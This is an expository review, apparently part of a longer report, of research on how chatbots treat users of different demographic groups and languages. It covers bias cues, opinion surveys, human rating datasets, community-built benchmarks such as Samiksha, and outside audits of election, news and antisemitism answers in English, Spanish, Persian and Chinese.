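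The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about the direction of the difference in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of these differences were small, though. Even for OLMo 2, outcomes for dialect speakers were only 4% to 8% higher or lower than for other users. With so many prompts, small differences in opposite directions can all be statistically significant.

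Invented biographies have a different weakness. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs, mostly written by a language model, contain caricatures that may exaggerate the results, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way. They reply that chatbots now store facts about their users, so a model may well have a description of the user. OpenAI's name study can be defended similarly. ChatGPT remembers names, so the finding that a name alone rarely changes the answer is useful even if a name represents a group poorly.

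Experiments can signal who the user is by putting people's real earlier chats with a model before each test question, as *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) did. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes this as the most realistic method, because every conversation has a history after its first message. But groups differ in what they talk about as well as in how they write. If one user has been chatting about cars and another about recipes, any difference in the advice they get may have little to do with their sex. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines how the topic of earlier messages affects later answers.

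Users also can't easily correct what a model infers about them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models conversations full of stereotypical hints. For some groups, the models kept responding according to the group they had inferred, even after the user stated a different one.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each result separately, and checking what else each cue changes, such as sentence length. This takes more work than using a list of names, but it would have prevented several of the contradictions between these experiments.

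### When different treatment is justified

Identical answers aren't always fair. A chatbot that gave a pregnant woman the same advice about a medicine as it gave a man could harm her. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or sex, but other experiments can't avoid it. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes real questions from a support forum for eating disorders and adds biographies that vary the user's vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race. Advice on cutting calories may suit one person and endanger another, so a chatbot may be right to change its answer according to the user's vulnerability, though a change based on race is much harder to defend.

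Matched prompts can reveal a difference between a model's answers but can't show which answer is better. To judge that, someone has to decide the right answer for each version, preferably before seeing the model's. In Omar and colleagues' cases, the clinical details were identical, and a group average is little help in deciding what a patient with a broken wrist needs. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the models might make, that more mental health assessments make sense for gay patients because depression is more common among them. Unneeded referrals also take up patients' time and can distract from the real complaint.

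Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against tailoring answers to a user's name. Tailoring them to the group a name suggests might please more users on average, but a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is. If 70% of people with a certain name are women, a chatbot that treats all of them as women is wrong about the other 30%. The case for tailoring is stronger when users have stated the relevant fact themselves.

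The kind of change in the answer also matters. A user with little schooling may welcome shorter sentences and fewer technical terms, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured wrong answers to science questions, which benefit nobody. An evaluator can tell helpful changes from harmful ones by checking whether every version of an answer contains the same essential facts, and then asking users from the group whether the wording suits them. Rickman's summaries fail the first check, because a reader needs to know about a woman's risk of fractures however gently the summary is worded.

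### Groups that researchers rarely test

Most of this evidence is in English and concerns race and gender in the United States. OpenAI's study left out age and social class, and treated gender as binary. Disability hardly appears, though a researcher could add it to a biography as easily as a job or nationality.

Older people appear more often as the subjects of records than as users. The records in Rickman's study all concerned older people, but he changed only their sex. There are few results on age, and they conflict. Elderly characters were among the worst served in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, while the systems in Priest's study were slightly more generous to complaints written in an older person's style.

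Groups within countries where low-resource languages are spoken get the least attention. In a partial exception, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), people in Bangladesh rated how well eight models could speak as men, women, supporters of two political parties, and members of four religions. The models did worst as Christians and Buddhists, both small minorities there. The study measured how well models imitate these groups, but not how they treat users who belong to them.

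The clinic in Addis Ababa would need its own cues. Names from an American list mean little in Ethiopia, where a name may suggest a religion or an ethnic group. Amharic also has different words for "you" for men and women, so a chatbot that doesn't use the polite form often has to guess the patient's sex to reply. The clinic could run its 400 questions twice, once with a 25-year-old patient and once with a 75-year-old, leaving out questions where age should change the answer. If nurses judged only one of the two answers acceptable in 20 of the pairs, the margin of error for the difference in acceptance rates between the two ages would be about 2 percentage points.

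## Whose values chatbots match: surveys and ratings by people

Two nurses can agree that a chatbot's answer is medically correct but disagree about whether it is good. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, and neither reply is more correct.

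A model trained on one population's ratings may suit other people less. Researchers check for this by giving models opinion surveys and by asking people from different groups to rate conversations. A difference in opinion is a performance gap only if it makes the model serve some users worse.

### Comparing a model with a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey had asked people in many countries. The researchers gave these questions to a model from Anthropic and compared the probability it assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option.

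Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the model's set of probabilities, Q the country's and M the average of the two, the score for one question is

1 − √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)).

H is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the options, and it is higher when answers are more evenly spread. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no option in common score 0. A country's overall score is the average over all questions.

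One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Assuming that everyone who didn't choose the economy chose democracy, the scores are:

| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

For the United States, the entropy is 0.747 for the average, 0.103 for the model and 0.978 for the country. The expression under the square root is 0.206, its square root is 0.45, and the score is 0.55.

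On this question, the model's answers were closer to Americans' than to Russians', but not close to either. Americans and Russians score 0.63 with each other on the same measure, so Americans' answers were more similar to Russians' than to the model's. Over the whole set of questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the human ratings used to train it came from North Americans. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey.

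Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did the same within the United States. They put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score takes the order of the options into account:

1 − W/(N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. GlobalOpinionQA's measure would give both models 0.

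Models trained on human ratings moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, but they didn't necessarily match those groups well. OpenAI's davinci, which had learned only from internet text, scored 0.77 for its match with both very liberal and very conservative Americans. The later text-davinci-003, also trained on human ratings, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.71 with very liberal Americans and 0.66 with very conservative ones. This was partly because it tended to put nearly all its probability on one option. Its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, for example, and few real groups are that united. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

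Researchers still use this method, though these models are long out of use. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages.

### Stereotypes and the limits of agreement

When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a given country would respond, its answers became most similar to that country's overall, but it could still get single questions badly wrong. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42.1% say it is acceptable. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time. The explanation it generated, that Russians tend to hold conservative views, was a stereotype that ignored how divided Russians are on the question.

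National averages help to spot a lean in a model's answers, but they are a poor guide to what it should tell one person. Even a chatbot that reproduced Russian opinion exactly would tell 31% of its users that such sex is wrong and 42% that it is fine, whatever those users believed.

Agreement with a group can also be undesirable. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model could match a group's racist views, and that no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They therefore call their dataset a probe and warn developers against treating it as a benchmark to maximise. The warning also applies in medicine, where a model that matches patients' views could repeat false beliefs about a drug that many of them share.

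### How stable the survey measures are

Some opinions that models appear to hold depend on the layout of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reversing the options could change a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

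Leaving out a neutral option can have a similar effect. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forced GPT-4o to favour one of two countries. When they added an option to express no preference, it chose that option in every comparison. This shows that the ranking of nationalities depended on the forced choice. It doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because developers can train a model to give neutral answers.

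Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability of 12 models on ten questions about subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. They used 30 versions of the instructions, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models,

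with each variation expressed as a standard deviation. If the three values are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences the researchers want to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%.

This test is strict. If the two sources of noise are independent, they combine to √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, and the example passes. The ratio also describes a single run of the questionnaire, and averaging over many wordings cancels much of the noise. That may be why the broad finding of a Western lean still held. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of the models on a standard map of the world's values, and all ten fell in the half that puts individual autonomy ahead of economic and physical security.

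A model's exact position on the map is much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved another by only 0.1. The remaining two models could not be placed on the map because they did not answer every question. Llama 3.1 did not answer on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, did not answer on national pride. Cultures differ sharply on these subjects, which safety training may also teach a model to avoid. All the questions were in English, so AceGPT might have behaved differently in Arabic.

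Results based on many questions depend less on which subjects the questions cover. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used 160 questions about 11 areas of values in 59 countries. Leaving out any one area barely changed the ranking of countries, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Khan and colleagues had found that grouping countries by only a few of six cultural dimensions gave results close to chance, while using most of them worked much better. Neither result rules out effects from how the questions are worded.

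Researchers can also give a model a decision to make instead of asking what it values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the two approaches using five versions of each prompt. Answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% relative to their average, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%.

### Asking people to rate conversations

Having people rate models' answers avoids the problem of surveying a model about its opinions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, including some about their own values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite.

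The ranking of models varied with who rated them. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. The ranking also varied with the subject. A small model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

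Kirk and colleagues then simulated a panel choosing one model for everybody. In the American data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white people chose models that the whole population liked more but people who were not white liked less. Even the most popular model was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

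The largest successor by number of participants is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which recruited the raters. HUMAINE had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, two at a time, in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth.

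Small shifts in rank may be due to chance. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. That gives a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points for a model that wins half its comparisons, and many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and the larger shift for age is probably real. Raters called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner, so ratings of everyday conversations seem to provide little evidence about safety.

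HUMAINE has almost 16 times as many participants as PRISM, but from only two countries. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose between four answers, including one that favoured a kind of value, such as tradition, one that favoured its opposite, and one that balanced the two. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy. Only 41% of people had preferences in the range that the models covered. This figure is approximate because the researchers classified the models' answers with GPT-4o, which matched their own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The lean was weaker in French, Italian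 and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

This uniformity also limits what developers can learn from a diverse group of raters, because someone who would like a traditional answer can't choose one if none is shown. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values. Models trained with standard methods could not learn traditional preferences well from PRISM's original answers, but improved substantially with the more varied sets. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons by prompting for diverse values in this way, and have released them as Community Alignment.

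Outsiders can seldom run such checks on other collections of ratings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses PRISM to train models on the ratings of representative panels, notes that public datasets rarely describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM does. Chatbot Arena's votes, for instance, come from anonymous visitors. In the sample that Zahra and colleagues examined, these visitors wrote mostly in English.

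### Tests that communities help to design

In all these studies, researchers decided what to measure. Uppadhyay and colleagues name two Indian projects, Pariksha and Samiksha, among the few that give communities a larger role.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers on the research team and at Karya, an Indian data company, wrote 20 questions for each language instead of translating them. Five concerned health, five finance and ten local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Karya's workers, many from rural and marginalised communities, made 90,000 judgements of the answers. GPT-4 graded the same answers, and Watts and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

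| Task and type of question | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Choosing the better answer, other | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, other | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 was least reliable when it had to score a single answer about local culture. It was also easily misled by made-up information stated confidently. When people had found made-up information in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. The large number of judgements doesn't make up for the small number of questions. If a model answers 80% of 20 questions well, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

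*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of Samiksha, which gave communities a say from the start, for healthcare chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which had already run chatbots, about what people ask and what a good reply looks like. They drew eight themes from the answers, such as maternal health and care for older relatives.

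Next, 15 native speakers, paid by Karya, wrote 810 questions of the kind they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The team also had speakers adapt 260 English questions from a real chatbot's records into each language, but left these out of the grading. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense on their own.

Finally, 23 native speakers, about half of whom had also written questions, graded answers from the models Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They judged whether each answer was clear, helpful, complete and apparently accurate, and recorded spoken explanations of their judgments. They also chose the better of two answers. They had no answer key, because many questions had no single right answer.

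Hamna and colleagues did not run a translated test alongside their own, so nobody knows how many failures it would have missed. The questions in their test show what a translated one would probably leave out. One person had dengue and had heard that papaya leaves would help. Another wanted to control diabetes without taking the tablets. A third said that older women at home advised breastfeeding immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevented it. A translated medical exam might cover these topics, but these patients also need help with a relative's advice or a reluctance to take medicine.

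People preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M in all three languages, so an organisation that relied on GPT-4o's ratings would have chosen the model that people liked less. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, which was also used as a judge, gave nearly every answer high marks and often overlooked missing information and small factual errors that people penalised. Each judge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two judges.

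Samiksha's question writers were all regular chatbot users aged 19 to 36, and all but one had been to university, so they poorly represented older patients in villages. The team's sample questions also influenced what they wrote. For example, a sample about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. The graders found accuracy hard to judge, and the health organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured reassuring, slightly optimistic replies, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations reported that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers wanted longer, more comforting ones.

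The clinic in Addis Ababa could avoid some of these problems by having nurses check the facts and patients of different ages judge the clarity and tone. Collecting the questions need not be expensive. Samiksha's 810 questions cost 10 rupees each, or 8,100 rupees in total (less than $100), not counting training and supervision.

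## Audits of chatbots in public use

Outside auditors question finished products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whereas Samiksha's graders judged answers from models that researchers had set up for the purpose. Audits can test things that a fixed benchmark usually misses, such as whether a chatbot gives the correct election deadline after a recent change.

### Voting rules in English and Spanish

One in five eligible Latino voters in California speaks only Spanish, according to UCLA research cited by Fortune (2024). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation, tested what such voters would learn from a chatbot. In June 2026, it put the same questions to six chatbots in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each of ten US states, it wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might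 ask, such as whether people can vote by mail, and five loaded questions about disputed claims. It asked each chatbot every question once in each language, which produced 2,400 answers.

The researchers compiled a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these, and seven analysts then gave each chatbot answer one of four grades. The top grade was for accurate, complete answers. The second was for answers that were correct on the main point but had an omission that could make a person lose their vote, such as a missing required step. The other two were for outdated answers and answers that were wrong in some other way.

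In English, 71% of the answers got the top grade, compared with 55% in Spanish, a gap of 16 points. (One passage of the report gives the gap as 14.) With 900 answers in each language, the margin of error for the gap is about 4 points. All six chatbots got the same 150 questions, so the answers aren't fully independent, but even counting the six answers to each question as one would widen the margin only to about 11 points.

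| Chatbot | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | more than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 points |

GPT-5.5's drop could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a single chatbot is about 8 points. Gemini came second in English, but its drop in Spanish could not be due to chance, so a good English score did not guarantee a good Spanish one.

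Nearly two thirds of the overall decline came from incomplete answers. A chatbot might omit a deadline or the fact that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). When asked simply whether people in a state can vote by mail, the chatbots gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish.

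The gap almost vanished on the loaded questions, where the chatbots refuted the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because journalists and fact-checkers have covered these claims thoroughly. But 81% of the English answers directed the user to an official source, compared with 69% of the Spanish ones. A language model graded this part, and analysts checked only 5% of its grades.

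The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They accessed five of the six chatbots through the companies' developer interfaces, with web search switched on. The public apps may have extra safeguards for elections.

### Antisemitism and the Iran war in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American advocacy group whose mission is to "stop the defamation of the Jewish people" and secure fair treatment for all (Eisenstat, *Written Statement*, 2023). In March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the ADL asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok questions in English and Persian about the war and about Jews. It concluded in *Lost in Translation: How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (2026) that all four named and rejected antisemitism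 less readily in Persian than in English.

ADL did not score the answers numerically, so it has no figure for how often each chatbot failed or how large the gap was. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, GPT-4.1 summarised the main points in each language, and researchers read the answers for recurring themes. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 answers and some of those quoted in the report. The number of answers is unclear. ADL gives a total of 800, but eight prompts, asked ten times each in two languages on four platforms, make 640. One of its examples is labelled "Prompt 10", so there may have been ten prompts.

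ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), says that the chatbots fail "without exception", which refers to the four platforms, not to every answer. When asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok answered no in both English and Persian. Its English response called the idea an echo of antisemitic conspiracy theories, while its Persian responses put more stress on Israel's influence, though one noted that the phrase often has antisemitic undertones. Gemini's answers differed more between the two languages. Asked whether American behaviour had been "Jewlike", it called the word an antisemitic trope in English but mostly discussed geopolitics in Persian. The Persian equivalent of the word is a common derogatory adjective, and ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism.

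People can disagree about how firmly a chatbot should object to a word, but some of the Persian answers were plainly out of date. On 13 March, two weeks after the first strikes, Claude described the war in detail in English, yet in one Persian answer it stated that there was officially no direct war between the two countries.

A failure to search the web would explain such answers, because a chatbot that doesn't search can draw only on its training data. ADL extracted nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. It could not compare Claude's links because copying Claude's answers removed them. The election audit found a similar pattern. Only a third of the unsourced answers to ordinary questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. On the loaded questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links.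 Neither audit tested whether more searching would have improved the answers. If it would, companies could close part of the gap by changing when their products search, without retraining the model.

### News in 14 languages

One in five British adults uses AI tools to keep up with the news, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). The largest audit of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC led it, and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions about current events to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the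 broadcaster. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sources were the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%).

The press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said the assistants did this "regardless of language or territory", but the rates varied widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%.

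These ranges don't reliably rank the languages, and the full report warns that the researchers did not design the study for that. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so the margin of error is around 9 points, too small to explain the whole range. But each newsroom graded its own set of answers, almost always in a single language, so poor results could come from either a strict newsroom or a language that the assistants handle badly. Four of the broadcasters worked in English, and comparing their ratings would give a rough idea of how much newsrooms differ. A better test would have the same bilingual journalists grade answers in two languages.

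Checking whether an answer linked to any source required no judgement. English answers were significantly more likely to include at least one link, which fits the pattern in the other two audits. Georgia's public broadcaster also noticed that most answers relied on widely available English summaries, even though its journalists had asked the assistants to use its own site.

All 14 languages in the study are spoken in Europe or the Caucasus, so it provides no evidence about Hindi or Amharic. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

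The only comparison over time comes from the BBC. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in its second. That drop is too large to be chance, but all the BBC's answers were in English, so nobody knows whether other languages improved as much. There seems to have been no later round, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

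### More favourable answers about China in Chinese

A chatbot can also describe a government differently in two languages without making a factual mistake in either. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Nine research assistants then compared unlabelled pairs of answers, both translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

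A slight but consistent difference in tone could produce this figure, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers in Chinese praised the government. Using a language model as the judge, the researchers found the same pattern in other models. It was stronger in larger ones, at 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. It also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. When the researchers repeated the comparison with current models, the answers in Chinese tended to be even more favourable.

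Waight and colleagues argue that the cause is state media in the training data. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for wording from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

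The researchers looked for traces of such text in commercial models by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers then ran an experiment on Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. To test whether any Chinese text might have the same effect, they trained other copies on random Chinese web pages and on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets about the same topics. Both made the model more favourable to the government, but less so than the scripted articles did.

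A final comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways.

The Llama experiment is strong evidence that state media can shift a model's answers. How much state media contributes to the difference in commercial models is harder to determine, because their developers also train them on ratings and safety examples that may vary by language. The researchers say that none of the six studies is decisive alone. They measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate, so the results can't show whether the Chinese answers were too favourable or the English ones too harsh.

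They expect such influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mostly in one country. Amharic meets both conditions, though Ethiopia was not among the 37 countries. The same mechanism may sometimes be useful. A clinic would want its chatbot to know the national vaccination schedule, and a smaller analysis of such schedules suggested that public health bodies can influence models too.

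### Confirmed harm and plausible harm

None of these audits identified a person who missed a chance to vote or was otherwise harmed because of a chatbot's answer. The clearest confirmed cases of harm from a language error involve older translation software. The newspaper Haaretz reported that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker in 2017 after Facebook's software translated "good morning" in his Arabic post as "attack them" in Hebrew. No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest. Police questioned him for several hours before releasing him.

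In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had rejected an Afghan refugee's asylum claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said that she went through one event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

In both cases officials relied on a translation that nobody had checked against the original. Language models now do much of this work and could cause the same kind of harm, but most of the evidence so far comes from tests. In the joint exercise by government institutes, for example, an agent agreed in Swahili to share patient records, but its tools were simulated. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* compared how three safety filters behaved in English and Farsi in a humanitarian scenario. Such tests make harm plausible and show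 developers where to look for it, but they don't establish that anyone has been harmed.

Lists of AI incidents can blur this distinction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards, including an earlier ADL audit, *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025). The reason given in the entry is that the biased models were already in use in classrooms and content moderation. The warning is reasonable, but counting such entries as injuries would overstate the known harm.

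The small number of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that chatbots are safe. The refugee's case was discovered only because someone who knew her language reviewed the documents. People who get a wrong answer about a benefit or a medicine may never learn that it was wrong, and may have nowhere to complain in their own language.

### Limits of outside audits

Products can change during an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* tested how Google's AI and ChatGPT answered voters' questions. Around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing written answers with lists of links, especially for questions about elections, so the auditors no longer had advice from Google to grade.

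Even an unchanged chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If it gets a question right 80% of the time in both English and Spanish, a single attempt in each language will produce one right and one wrong answer in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. These chance differences largely cancel out across 900 answers, but a striking pair of examples proves very little. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks to account for this variation. This takes a lot of work, and Full Fact's first report covers only 22 questions.

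Results also depend on which questions the auditors ask and what they count as a failure. ISD found fault with 29% of English answers about elections. The research group Forum AI had earlier reported that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's broader definition of failure explains only part of the gap, because it also found factual errors in nearly 36% of the answers, while ISD graded 12% as outdated or wrong. The two groups asked different questions, and neither set was a random sample of what voters ask.

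Comparing two languages avoids part of this problem, since the same questions and grades apply to both. But the measured gap still depends on the questions. ISD found a gap of 16 points between English and Spanish with ordinary questions and two points with loaded ones. An auditor who had asked only loaded questions, as ADL mostly did in Persian, would have concluded that Spanish speakers were served almost as well as English speakers.

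Auditors also can't see what people do with an answer. A voter who gets a wrong deadline in Spanish may check the official website, ask a relative or miss the election. Suppose 18% of answers are outdated or wrong. If one user in ten acts on an answer without checking it, wrong answers will mislead 1.8% of users. If half of users do, the figure rises to 9%. Only research that follows users, such as trials that measure outcomes, can establish which figure is closer.

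The clinic in Addis Ababa could learn more about its own chatbot than an outsider could. With patients' consent, it could collect their real questions, ask the chatbot 50 of them every week and have a nurse grade the answers. If the share of good answers fell from 90% to 70% after an update, the 20-point drop would exceed the margin of error of about 15 points, so the clinic would have good reason to investigate. A nurse could also call a few patients and ask what they did after reading the reply.

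## Field trials, usage data and the case for deploying before all the evidence is in

Field trials, which measure whether people end up better off with a tool, are rare in places where other evidence is also scarce. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a search of more than 280,000 scientific papers that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 of them tested a tool for frontline care with real staff and patient data in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured a causal effect on patients' health, on the quality or amount of care, or on its cost. The search covered AI of every kind, so only some of the 17 can be studies of chatbots that talk to patients in a low-resource language.

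### Two studies of one tool in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the model checks it in the background, but the officer makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick if it has no concerns, a yellow bell if it has advice the officer may want to open, or a red pop-up that the officer must read before continuing.

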